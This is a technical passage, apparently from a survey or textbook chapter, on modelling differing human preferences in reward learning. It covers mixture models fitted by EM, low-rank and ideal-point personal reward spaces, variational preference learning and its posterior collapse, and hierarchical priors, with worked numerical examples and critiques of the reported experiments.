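It may be simplest to ask people what they like before choosing any comparisons. Palan and colleagues start with the person's own demonstration and keep it among the options until the person prefers something else. For someone with several favourites, a team could ask for one demonstration of each.

### Settling on the lesser peak

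Even with a correct reward function, a program can make a poor choice if its search stops at a lower peak. Suppose the tea drinker gives hot tea a reward of 1.5 and iced tea a reward of 1. A program that starts at 5 °C and tries only small changes will stay there, as in the flood-wall example. With one or two features, a program can avoid this by checking a fine grid of all the options. Ten features at ten levels each give ten billion combinations, so the program has to rely on a limited search. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) develops local search methods for the comparison model described above. Any local search can stop at a lower peak, but starting it from several widely separated points reduces the risk.

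People can settle on a lesser peak too. A photographer who owns the all-B kit from the earlier example may use it every day, although the all-A kit has a higher reward. A program that assumes people choose from all possible options would conclude that the photographer prefers B. Levine and Koltun, in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, drop this assumption by approximating the reward only around the demonstration, which then only has to be better than similar behaviour. This avoids the false conclusion that the photographer prefers B, but learning which kit has the higher reward takes more than the photographer's behaviour, such as a direct comparison of the two kits.

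Comparing the system's choice with the model's rewards and the person's preferences helps to show whether the search or the model is at fault. If the system serves iced tea although the model gives hot tea a higher reward, the search has stopped too early, and restarting it from other temperatures may find the better cup. If the model gives hot tea a low reward but the person prefers it, more searching won't help, and the model needs more comparisons that include hot tea.

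## Fitting a small number of distinct reward functions

If a population consists of a few groups with different tastes, a team can fit one reward function per group without knowing who belongs to which. It needs several answers from each person and a record of which answers came from the same person. Suppose person i makes nᵢ comparisons and prefers option aᵢⱼ to option bᵢⱼ in the j-th one. With K reward functions r₁ to r_K, held by shares α₁ to α_K of the population, the probability of all the answers is

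$$L=\prod_i\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\prod_{j=1}^{n_i}\sigma\big(r_k(a_{ij})-r_k(b_{ij})\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and a single reward function has to explain all of one person's answers.

Maximising L is awkward because the unknowns depend on each other. If the team knew everyone's group, it could fit each reward function in the ordinary way. If it knew the reward functions, it could work out everyone's group with Bayes' rule. Expectation–maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between the two:

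1. For each person, calculate the probability of belonging to each group:

$$z_{ik}=\frac{\alpha_k\prod_j\sigma\big(r_k(a_{ij})-r_k(b_{ij})\big)}{\sum_{l}\alpha_l\prod_j\sigma\big(r_l(a_{ij})-r_l(b_{ij})\big)}$$

2. Refit every reward function to everyone's answers, counting person i's answers with weight zᵢₖ when fitting function k.
3. Set each share αₖ to the average of zᵢₖ over all people.
4. Repeat until L stops rising.

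If step 2 finds the best fit each time, no round can lower L.

### One round by hand

Suppose reward depends only on the length of an answer, and every comparison is between two answers 100 words apart. The starting guess is that group 1 gives each extra 100 words a reward of +2, group 2 gives it −2, and the groups are equally large. A person picks the longer answer with probability 0.88 under the first function and 0.12 under the second, so after one such choice, the probability that they belong to group 1 is 0.88. If they pick the longer answer three times out of four, the odds that they belong to group 1 are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, which is a probability of 0.98.

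| Person | Longer answer chosen | Probability of group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 of 4 | 0.9997 |
| Bob | 3 of 4 | 0.98 |
| Carol | 3 of 4 | 0.98 |
| Dan | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Eve | 0 of 4 | 0.0003 |

The probabilities add up to 3.46 people in group 1 and 1.54 in group 2, so the new shares are 69% and 31%. Weighted by these probabilities, group 1 picked the longer answer 78.6% of the time, so its new weight on length is ln(0.786/0.214), or about 1.3. Group 2 picked it 18.1% of the time, which gives a weight of −1.5.

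In the next round, Dan's probability of belonging to group 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.74, although he chose each length equally often. This is mainly because group 1 now looks larger.

### Demonstrations with several intentions

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) applied EM to demonstrations. Here too, one driver may be careful on one trip and in a hurry on the next. In the formula above, each trajectory replaces a person, and the probability of its actions replaces that of the comparison answers. Step 2 becomes inverse reinforcement learning on weighted trajectories.

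Any IRL method can do step 2. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues proposed one that makes each action's probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the long-run reward expected after the action, and adjusts the reward weights to make the demonstrated actions more probable. They compared it with six other methods on a 16 by 16 grid. With 30 or more demonstrations, it earned the most reward. Maximum-entropy IRL earned less, which they attribute to the demonstrations being short. The comparison supports their choice of IRL method, but it doesn't test the clustering because it used only one expert.

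Given a new trajectory, the fitted model calculates the probability of each intention and averages the reward functions, weighted by those probabilities. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues show that the best plan for this average has the highest expected reward. In the length example, after a person chooses the longer answer once, the average weight is 0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 2 = 1.52. Before any choice the average is 0, so the system scores both lengths equally, although everyone in the population prefers one or the other.

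### Leaving the number of functions open

EM requires the number of groups, K, to be chosen in advance. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) avoids this by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of groups. After M trajectories, the next one joins an existing group of nₖ members with prior probability nₖ/(M + c) and starts a new group with prior probability c/(M + c). With groups of six and three trajectories and c = 1, these probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%.

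The fitting uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, as in the study by Myers and colleagues. For each trajectory, the program proposes a group using the prior probabilities. If the group is new, the program gives it a new reward function. It accepts or rejects the proposal by comparing how well the proposed and current reward functions explain the trajectory. It then adjusts each group's reward function slightly towards a better fit, with some random noise.

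The choice of c still builds in an assumption about the number of groups. With c = 1, the expected number under the prior is about 3 for 10 trajectories and 7 or 8 for 1,000.

In a simulated driving task, three drivers had different preferences about lanes, speed and collisions. Choi and Kim measured how much value a driver would lose if a program planned with the learned reward function instead of the true one.

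| Method | Average number of groups found | Loss on training trajectories | Loss on a new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate function for each trajectory | n/a | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| EM, at most 3 functions | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| EM, at most 6 functions | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior on rewards | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior on rewards | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

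EM did worst when the maximum number of groups was set to the true number of drivers. It found only 2.2 groups on average, so it must often have put two drivers in the same group, and learning one reward function for both worked much worse than not grouping the trajectories at all.

Choi and Kim also used an 8 by 8 grid with three reward functions. With only a few trajectories per function, the Dirichlet process and EM both grouped the trajectories poorly and did about as well as fitting each trajectory separately. With more trajectories, both beat separate fitting, and the Dirichlet process did significantly better than EM.

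### Mixtures for chatbot rewards

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a mixture of reward functions to comparisons of chatbot answers, as a first step towards training a chatbot that serves the worst-off group as well as possible. Its version of EM starts from pretrained reward models and assigns each user entirely to the function that best explains all of that user's choices. GPT-4 simulated the users from written descriptions of two kinds of preference. With 30 training users of each kind, the algorithm had grouped all 60 correctly after the fourth round, and results were similar on three datasets.

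This test was easy because the two groups were the same size, the program was given the number of groups, and everyone within a group followed the same description. Real users with weak or mixed preferences would be harder to sort.

Assigning each person entirely to one group can also create groups out of noise. Suppose nobody cares about length and everyone answers three comparisons by tossing a coin. People who picked the longer answer at least twice go into group 1, and the rest go into group 2. Group 1 then picked the longer answer 75% of the time and group 2 picked it 25% of the time, so refitting gives length weights of 1.1 and −1.1, and nobody changes group in the next round. EM with probabilities would reduce the 75% to 68% in one round and then move slowly towards 50%. More answers per person also help, since full assignment with 30 coin tosses each gives 57% and 43%.

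MiCRo, the method of Shen and colleagues, works without a record of who answered. Each comparison is a separate draw from the mixture, and the shares depend on the prompt x. The loss for a comparison in which a beats b is

$$-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,a)-r_k(x,b)\big)+0.5\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_k(x)\log f_k(x)$$

A small network called a router calculates the shares fₖ(x). The second term penalizes unequal shares to keep one function from receiving nearly all the weight. With two functions, moving from 50:50 to 90:10 raises the penalty by 0.18 per comparison, so the fitted shares are poor estimates of how many people hold each preference.

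A second stage trains the router to weight the functions using the prompt and a description of the user's criterion, such as technical accuracy. It uses 50 labelled comparisons per criterion. For each comparison, the program multiplies every function's share by e^(−loss/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one, and the router learns to predict these new shares. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or less, so the router in effect learns to pick the single best function. If one function's loss is only 0.01 lower than another's, its share is multiplied by a factor at least 22,000 times as large.

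They trained on RPR (the nine-criterion data described earlier), HelpSteer2 (in which people rated answers on five qualities), and preference-700K (which combines many public datasets). The table gives average accuracy across criteria.

| Trained on | Tested on | One function | Mixture with fixed shares | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | RPR | 66% | 78% | 82% |
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76% | 76% | 78% |
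| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 78% | 78% | 81% |
| preference-700K | RPR | 80% | 79% | 81% |

The gain was largest when the training data contained only pairs on which the criteria conflicted. On preference-700K, MiCRo scored only one percentage point higher than a single reward function, a difference that could easily be chance with about 700 test comparisons. MiCRo also had labelled examples of each criterion, which the other two methods lacked, so the table doesn't show how much of its advantage came from the mixture.

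The fixed-share mixture does not have that help, and the evidence for it is weak. Its 78% in the first row is doubtful, because Shen and colleagues report the same nine scores whether the mixture was trained on RPR or HelpSteer2. In a repeat with a larger base model, it scored 61% on RPR, compared with 62% for a single reward function. Shen and colleagues describe this mixture as the approach of Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF, but it treats each comparison separately, while MaxMin-RLHF uses all of a user's answers together.

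*PrefMoE* (2026) uses several "experts" inside one reward model for robot trajectories. A gating network blends the experts' outputs into a final reward based on the trajectory. Experts can specialise in different kinds of behaviour, but each trajectory still gets one number. The model is therefore a more flexible single reward function, unlike a mixture, which keeps conflicting reward functions separate.

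### How many functions to fit

Adding a function never lowers the best achievable fit to the training answers, so the fit alone can't determine the number of functions, K. A better method is to fit models with one, two, three and more functions and compare how well they predict the answers of people left out of training. The Bayesian information criterion takes less computation. It subtracts ½ ln n from the log-likelihood for each parameter, where n is the number of people. With 200 people and ten features, another reward function adds ten weights and a share, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by about 29 to be selected. Neither method can recover the number of groups if the questions in the dataset don't distinguish them.

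Using too few functions generally did more harm in the experiments than using too many. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy on RPR was lower with one or five functions than with larger numbers, where it was stable. The main drawback of extra functions was that the router needed more labelled examples. Choi and Kim's results with EM also suggest that too few functions are worse than too many.

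A team can therefore start with more functions than it expects to need and merge those that make nearly the same predictions on held-out data, as Shen and colleagues suggest. Their ten RPR functions seem to follow only about three patterns. Three picked the more factually accurate answer 96% of the time, but the more linguistically creative one at most 28% of the time. Six mostly did the opposite. The last did well on both clarity and humour. The mixture captured the main conflict in the data, between accuracy and creativity, rather than nine separate criteria.

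### Poor starts and swapped labels

If both functions in the length example start with the same weight, everyone has a 50% chance of belonging to each group. Fitting then uses the same pooled answers for both functions. People chose the longer option in 12 of those 20 answers, so both functions get a weight of 0.41 and stay identical in every later round.

Less extreme starts can also lead to a poor solution, and Choi and Kim blame this for the large variation in EM's results on their grid. When this happens, runs from different starting points usually end with different values of L. The standard remedy is to make many runs and keep the one with the highest L. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) instead groups the demonstrations by their features and starts EM from those groups. This is quick, but two drivers with the same preferences and different destinations may have very different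 features, so some random starts are worth including too.

The numbering of the groups is arbitrary, so group 1 in one run may be group 2 in another. If a team averages the two runs by group number, weights of +2 and −2 become 0, which fits neither group. The team should first match the groups by their predictions on a fixed set of comparisons. It can also avoid labels by reporting how often each pair of people ends up in the same group.

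### Minorities that disappear

Chakraborty and colleagues first measured how accurately a single reward function predicts a minority's choices. With two groups of equal size, its accuracy was 67% for one and 70% for the other. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

A mixture can also fail to learn a minority's reward function. If ten times as many people prefer long answers as short ones, someone who picks the shorter answer once has only a 42% chance of belonging to the minority, even when the model has the correct reward functions. After three short choices out of four, the chance is 85%. With few answers per person, much of the minority's data therefore goes towards fitting the majority's function. If K is too small, EM may also use its second function to split the majority, because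 a small difference among many people can improve the fit more than a large difference among a few. Chakraborty and colleagues tested clustering only on groups of equal size, so their test doesn't show whether EM would have found the minority at ten to one.

Measuring accuracy for each person can reveal this failure, which average accuracy hides. If every function predicts some people's held-out answers badly, those people may be a missing group. The team can then collect more answers from them or add a function. A small group may still have too little data to train a whole reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) criticises MaxMin-RLHF for assuming that the groups have nothing in common, and uses the same feature extractor for all groups. The model then only has to learn how much each group values the shared features.

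### Groups that don't reflect values

A mixture may separate people who have the same preferences but answer with different consistency. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists expertise, attention, consistency and values as ways annotators vary. Suppose everyone prefers longer answers, but careful people pick them 88% of the time and careless people 62%. A mixture may fit weights of 2 and 0.5 on length and report two groups, although both weights rank every pair in the same order.

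To check whether a mixture has found groups with different rankings, a team can fit one shared reward function and multiply it by a factor β for each person, which reflects how consistently that person answers. If this model predicts new answers as well as the mixture does, the data provide no evidence that the groups' rankings differ. The groups might still differ in how much they care about a feature such as length, since comparisons can't distinguish weak preferences from careless answers.

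*PEBS* (2026) reports that annotators differ in how they use a 0–100 rating scale, and that a pooled reward model fits an average rater who matches no actual person. A mixture fitted to raw scores could separate raters by how generous they are rather than by their tastes. Comparing only scores from the same rater removes this difference, because generous and strict raters with the same tastes still rank the answers in the same order.

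Writing style is harder to rule out. A group that seems to value thorough advice may simply prefer longer answers. If length alone predicts the group's choices almost as well as its fitted reward function, the team can ask the groups to compare new pairs of answers of equal length. If the groups still disagree, length doesn't fully explain the difference between them.

A group may have a real, stable preference that a developer doesn't want to serve. Shen and colleagues warn that a mixture can learn harmful preferences as a separate reward function. They suggest testing each function on safety data and switching off any that gives unusually high scores to the rejected answers.

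### Fixed or changing membership

The formula at the start of this section gives each person one reward function for all their choices. That fails for someone who likes long answers about history but short recipes. If half the questions are about history and half are about recipes, this person picks the longer answer about half the time and looks as undecided as Dan. The team can detect the failure by calculating the person's probability of belonging to each group separately for each topic and checking whether it changes sharply.

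In its first stage, MiCRo's shares can vary with the prompt but not with the person, so it could learn that people usually want short recipes, but not that Ann wants long ones. Letting the shares depend on both the person and the prompt would cover both cases, but it would require answers from each person on each kind of prompt.

The same choice arises with demonstrations. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues and Choi and Kim assume one reward function per trajectory. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015) allows the reward function to change within a trajectory, as when a driver heading to lunch by motorway switches routes because an electronic toll comes into effect. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* divides the observations into groups that simple reward functions can explain. With smaller units, a model can capture more changes of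 mind, but each unit contains less evidence about which reward function produced it. If every comparison could come from a different function, one person's answers would no longer be linked, and the mixture would be as hard to recover as it is from anonymous data.

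## Giving each person a position in a shared space of reward functions

A mixture needs a reward function for every combination of tastes. If people differ only in whether they like long answers, two functions are enough. If they also differ in whether they like formal language, and the two tastes are unrelated, the mixture needs four. For ten unrelated tastes, it would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions. A model that gives each person a weight for each taste needs only ten numbers per person, and it can also represent someone who likes long answers a little.

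Such a model represents each person's reward function as a position in a shared space. The team learns the space from many people's answers, then uses a few answers from a new person to find that person's position. Like mixture models of people, this approach requires a record of which answers came from the same person.

### Weighted sums of base reward functions

The simplest version has B base reward functions R₁ to R_B, which everyone shares, and gives person i a weight on each. For a prompt x and an answer y,

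$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{B}w_{ib}\,R_b(x,y)$$

Suppose one base function adds 1 for every 100 words and another adds 1 for each step up in formality. If Ann's weights are 2 and −1, an answer that is 100 words longer and one step more formal is worth 1 more to her, so she picks it 73% of the time. Researchers call such models low-rank because the table of everyone's reward for every answer is the product of two much smaller tables. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict what someone will like from a few ratings.

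Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn the base functions from the data. They start with an existing reward model that describes each prompt and answer by 4,096 numbers, and make each base function a weighted sum of those numbers. If person i preferred aᵢⱼ to bᵢⱼ in the j-th of nᵢ comparisons, training minimises

$$\sum_i\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\log\left(1+e^{-(r_i(a_{ij})-r_i(b_{ij}))}\right)$$

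over the base functions and everyone's weights together. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, divided by nᵢ so that people who answer more questions don't count for more. For a newcomer, the program keeps the base functions fixed and minimises the same loss over that person's weights alone.

LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1, so someone who dislikes long answers needs a base function that penalises length. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the same formula but allow any weights, including negative ones. Finding a newcomer's weights is then ordinary logistic regression, which is a convex problem. But if a newcomer makes only three choices and picks the longer answer each time, a larger weight on length always fits better, so the weight grows without limit unless the team penalises large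 weights. LoRe's constraint prevents this, because the blend's reward gap between two answers can never exceed the largest gap given by any of its base functions.

Barreto and colleagues suggest reading each learned feature as a criterion that people use. This interpretation needs checking, because different sets of base functions can give identical rewards. For example, weights of 1 on length and 0 on formality give the same reward function as weights of ½ on "length plus formality" and ½ on "length minus formality", so the comparisons can't show which pair of base functions is the natural one.

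To test their method, Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs. Each simulated user liked or disliked every feature, which allows 8,192 different users. The program was not given these features and learned 32 of its own from users' comparisons of answers. Given ten comparisons from a new user, it correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices, averaged over 500 new users. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with the same ten comparisons in their prompts.

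In the same experiment, a reward model trained on everyone's pooled answers did no better when its last layer was adjusted for each newcomer. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing people miss what people disagree about. This is plausible, since pooled training does little to make a model represent length if half the users like it and half dislike it. But the last layer of a language model has far more weights than ten answers can determine, which could by itself explain the result. LoRe builds its base functions from the features of a pooled reward model and still did well on simulated users, which suggests that such features don't always miss these disagreements.

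Bose and colleagues took ten existing reward models and gave each simulated user a random blend of them. They trained on 1,000 users with 45 comparisons each, then tested on 1,000 new users with nine comparisons each.

| Simulated users | Single reward function | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all weight on one model | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Intermediate | 87.2% | 93.6% |
| Most mixed | 93.1% | 96.1% |

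These users fit LoRe's assumptions exactly, because their weights were non-negative and summed to 1. The experiment is good evidence that nine comparisons can locate someone in such a space, but it can't show that real people's tastes have this structure. Bose and colleagues also report gains on answers from real people.

A team with a fixed budget of questions has to decide how many people to ask. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its loss on the whole population. With m people and n comparisons each, the main term of the bound is proportional to

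$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

where V_within is the variance of the loss across one person's comparisons and V_between is the variance of the average loss across people. Suppose these are 0.09 and 0.01, and the team can afford 1,000 comparisons. The square root is 0.033 for ten people with 100 comparisons each, 0.014 for 100 people with ten each, and 0.010 for 1,000 people with one each. The last option has the lowest bound, but one answer can't locate anyone in a space with several dimensions. In this example, 100 people with ten comparisons each is nearly as good and leaves enough data to estimate each person's weights.

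### Distance from an ideal point

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950 that each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that political scientists and psychometricians have long used such models.

Suppose the options lie on a line and a person always chooses the one closer to their ideal point. If the person prefers 0 to 4, the ideal is below the midpoint, 2. Preferring 1 to 0 puts it above 0.5, and preferring 1 to 2 puts it below 1.5. These last two answers place the ideal between 0.5 and 1.5, which makes the first answer redundant. Asking about 0 and 2, whose midpoint is 1, would halve the remaining range. In a plane, each answer rules out everything on one side of the line halfway between the two options.

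A reward function that is linear in x can't have a peak between 0 and 2, but a weighted sum can if one of its base functions is a square. For an ideal point a,

$$-(x-a)^2=-x^2+2ax-a^2$$

The last term is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect choices. This leaves the base functions −x² and x, with weights of 1 and 2a. An ideal-point model is therefore a weighted sum in which everyone has the same weight on the squared term.

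Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, learn the space along with people's positions in it. With the sign changed so that higher is better (they treat distance as a cost), their first version is

$$r_i(x,y)=-\lVert f(x,y)-f(a_i)\rVert^2,\qquad a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,p_k$$

Here f is a small neural network that everyone shares, and p₁ to p_K are prototype ideal points. Each person's ideal point aᵢ is a combination of the prototypes, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Training adjusts the network, the prototypes and everyone's weights to reduce either the logistic loss or a hinge loss, which is zero once the preferred option leads by a set margin. To add a newcomer, the program fits only that person's weights. The program can use the average position of earlier people until the newcomer has answered a question.

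The blend keeps everyone among the prototypes. If the prototypes on the line are at 1 and 3, the person in the example must be between 1 and 1.5. This narrows the range without another question, but the narrower range is wrong if the person's ideal is 0.6.

In a second version, the ideal point depends on the prompt, so one person can want long answers about history but short recipes. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of their weighted sum.

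A learned space can also represent someone whose reward function has two peaks, such as the tea drinker who likes 5 °C and 65 °C but not 35 °C. Suppose each cup is at the point (T, |T − 35|), where T is its temperature in °C. An ideal point at (35, 60) is then about 42 units from the 5 °C and 65 °C cups and 60 units from the 35 °C cup. Someone who likes only hot tea can have an ideal point at (65, 30) in the same plane.

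Chen and colleagues tested PAL on real comparisons between images. They added colour filters to the images and simulated two groups of people who preferred different filters. When the choices depended most on the filters, PAL predicted 95.2% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% for a single reward function. On real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy for people in the training data was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten, so personal positions made almost no difference.

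The data may partly explain that result. Chen and colleagues point out that the summary project gave its labellers a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed well enough with the researchers. In the original image data, people agreed on 94% of the pairs that more than one person had labelled. Such data contain little disagreement for a personal model to learn. Chen and colleagues also found in simulations that modelling differences between people could lower accuracy when each person had given too few answers, and that newcomers needed more comparisons as the number of prototypes grew.

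### Encoding a person's past answers

Variational preference learning (VPL) replaces the search for a newcomer's weights with a neural network that outputs the position directly. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train it in four steps:

1. An encoder takes several comparisons by one person, with that person's answers. It outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over vectors z.
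2. The program draws one vector z from this distribution.
3. A second network, the decoder, takes an option and z and outputs a reward r(option, z).
4. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two such rewards into a prediction for another comparison by the same person.

If Dᵢ is the set of comparisons that the encoder received and the person preferred a to b in the new one, the loss is

$$-\mathbb E_{z\sim q(z\mid D_i)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(a,z)-r(b,z)\big)\Big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z\mid D_i)\,\Big\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\Big)$$

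The first term penalises bad predictions. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a standard normal prior. For each coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation s, it equals ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). This is 0 when μ = 0 and s = 1, and about 2.3 when μ = 2 and s = 0.5. The penalty keeps everyone's vectors in one region, so a newcomer's vector is likely to be near vectors the decoder has trained on.

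After a newcomer answers a few questions, the encoder outputs a distribution for z, with no further fitting. The width of the distribution shows how uncertain the person's position is, so the program can choose questions by information gain. In Poddar and colleagues' simulated control tasks, choosing questions this way reached the same performance with half as many questions.

Their main test on chatbot answers also used simulated users. In one dataset, two users ranked four kinds of pet differently. In the others, each user judged answers by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, using scores from the public UltraFeedback dataset. The figures below are for models based on GPT-2.

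| Dataset | Users | Single reward function | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disagreements only | 2 | 63% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 53% | 61% |

Poddar and colleagues removed the UltraFeedback pairs on which all users agreed. With two users, this left only pairs on which they disagreed, so any single reward function had to score about 50%. The 75% shows that the encoder can often tell two types of user apart from a few answers to a fixed set of survey questions, but not how well VPL handles a new user whose tastes differ from those in training. On the four-user dataset, Barreto and colleagues got 61.6% with reward features, almost the same as VPL, although they could only approximate the original procedure.

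### When the vector carries no information

VPL can undergo posterior collapse, where every person gets nearly the same distribution over vectors and the decoder's output does not depend on z. The second term of the loss then falls to zero, and the model behaves like a single reward function.

The two-part loss can favour ignoring the vector. In the earlier example of two equally large groups with opposite preferences, knowing a person's group lowered the average prediction penalty by about 0.33 per comparison. A vector that always identifies the group has an average divergence of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the two terms have equal weight, the vector therefore lowers the total loss only if it helps to predict at least three comparisons. More generally, a vector can't improve the prediction of one new comparison by more than its average divergence, so with equal weights, using it for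 only one comparison can't lower the total loss. A team can avoid this by predicting several comparisons from each vector or reducing the weight on the divergence term.

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives direct evidence of collapse. It compares the decoder's predictions when given the encoder's vector with its predictions when given random noise from the prior. Under VPL, the difference stayed negligible throughout training. The encoder's means and variances carried some information at first but soon drifted to those of the prior. With the paper's method, swap-guided preference learning, the difference persisted, so the vector still affected the predictions.

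A team can run a similar check by giving the decoder another person's vector. If held-out predictions are just as good, the model isn't personalising. The check is necessary because a model that doesn't personalise can still be fairly accurate when most people agree.

More varied training examples may also help the encoder. When Poddar and colleagues moved to larger datasets with more users, they found it essential to pair each comparison with four or eight different samples of the same person's other answers.

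*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) also reports posterior collapse in VPL, in two simulated control environments, but describes a different fault, in which the encoder's means stopped being valid numbers and training broke down. This failure is obvious, whereas a model that ignores its vector can train without any visible error.

### Putting rewards on one scale

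Poddar and colleagues found that different vectors could produce rewards of very different sizes. When one robot controller has to learn to serve everyone, the people with the largest rewards dominate its training. Poddar and colleagues' example of the problem is two options worth 100 and 50 to one person and 50 and 0 to another, but those rewards differ only by a constant. The more serious cause is that the simulated people never contradict themselves, so their choices don't determine how much more they value one option than another.

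Their remedy replaces each reward with the average predicted chance that the option beats others from the data:

$$\tilde r(a,z)=\mathbb E_b\Big[\sigma\big(r(a,z)-r(b,z)\big)\Big]$$

This is always between 0 and 1, and amounts to a Borda count for one person. It improved results in the maze-navigation task. An alternative, dividing each person's rewards by their average, failed badly. One likely reason is that the zero point is arbitrary, so the average may be close to zero or negative.

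The rescaling discards real differences along with false ones. If the comparison set has three options worth 0, 5 and 50, their rescaled rewards are 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. Options worth 0, 5 and 10 get the same values to two decimal places. In the first set, an even gamble between the best and worst options is worth 25, five times as much as the middle option, but after rescaling both are worth about 0.50. A system that has to weigh risks could therefore choose differently if it used the rescaled rewards.

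### Positions or groups

Positions have the clearest advantage when tastes vary independently, as with Barreto and colleagues' 8,192 possible users. They also suit people whose tastes differ by degree. If the population has two or three tight groups, a mixture can learn faster, because one informative answer may identify a person's group and with it a whole reward function.

A shared space can still contain groups. In PAL, for instance, a person with all their weight on one prototype belongs to that prototype's group. Among the three simulated populations, LoRe's gain over a single reward function was biggest in the one where nearly every user followed one of ten models. Bose and colleagues didn't compare LoRe with a mixture, so the result doesn't show which is better for clustered tastes. The simulations also provide little evidence about smoothly varying tastes, because even in the most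 mixed population, a typical user's weights were about as concentrated as an even split between two of the ten models.

The choice of prior matters most when a newcomer has made few choices. Suppose half the population gives each extra 100 words a reward of 2 and the other half gives it −2. A normal prior with the same mean and variance has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so its density is highest at 0, a reward that nobody has. After a newcomer picks the longer of two answers that differ by 100 words, the probability that they will do so again is 0.79 under the correct mixture. It is 0.70 under the normal prior, because mild preferences are still likely under that prior. When the reward is linear in the position, a normal prior combined with Bradley–Terry choices always produces a belief with a single peak. Such a model can't represent the belief that a person is probably at one of two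 extremes and not in between. With many choices, both models approach the right position.

VPL's prior is also normal, but its decoder can reduce the blurring. The decoder is a neural network, so it can assign one reward function to all negative values of a coordinate and another to all positive values, which turns one bell curve into two groups. Poddar and colleagues' encoder put their two types of user in separate clusters. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) replaces the normal prior with a Gumbel-Softmax distribution, a smoothed version of picking one of several categories. This can make vectors near a few separate points more probable than those in between.

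All these methods depend on newcomers caring about the same things as earlier people. If nobody in the training data cared whether an answer cites its sources, the space may have no direction for that preference, and no position will fit a newcomer who has it. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* partly relaxes this assumption by looking for low-rank structure in the parameters of everyone's reward models together, without requiring all the models to use the same features. It still relies on people having something in common, since a newcomer's few answers can't determine a whole reward model on their own.

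## Learning a prior over reward functions from earlier tasks

Suppose a newcomer prefers a long answer with citations to a short answer without them. They may like long answers or citations, and if the two tastes are equally strong, the choice fits both explanations equally well. If nine times as many earlier people liked long answers as liked citations, length is nine times as likely to be the reason. The belief about what people tend to like, formed before seeing the newcomer's choice, is called a prior.

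The ambiguity gets worse as the reward function gets more flexible. LoRe's reward functions use 4,096 features. If a team fitted a separate weight for each feature to one person's ten comparisons, the weights could change in at least 4,086 independent directions without affecting the fit. Many of those changes would alter the predictions for new comparisons. Earlier tasks show which changes are plausible. A task here is one reward function to infer, such as one person's preferences or the goal of one job.

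### A distribution over reward functions

A hierarchical Bayesian model treats each task's reward function as a draw from a shared distribution. Let wᵢ be the reward weights for task i, Dᵢ the data from that task, and θ the parameters of the shared distribution:

$$w_i\sim p(w\mid\theta),\qquad D_i\sim p(D\mid w_i)$$

One way to learn θ, called empirical Bayes, picks the value that makes the earlier data most probable, averaged over the weights that each task might have:

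$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\prod_i\int p(D_i\mid w)\,p(w\mid\theta)\,dw$$

The learned distribution then serves as the prior for a new task:

$$p(w\mid D_{\text{new}},\hat\theta)\ \propto\ p(D_{\text{new}}\mid w)\,p(w\mid\hat\theta)$$

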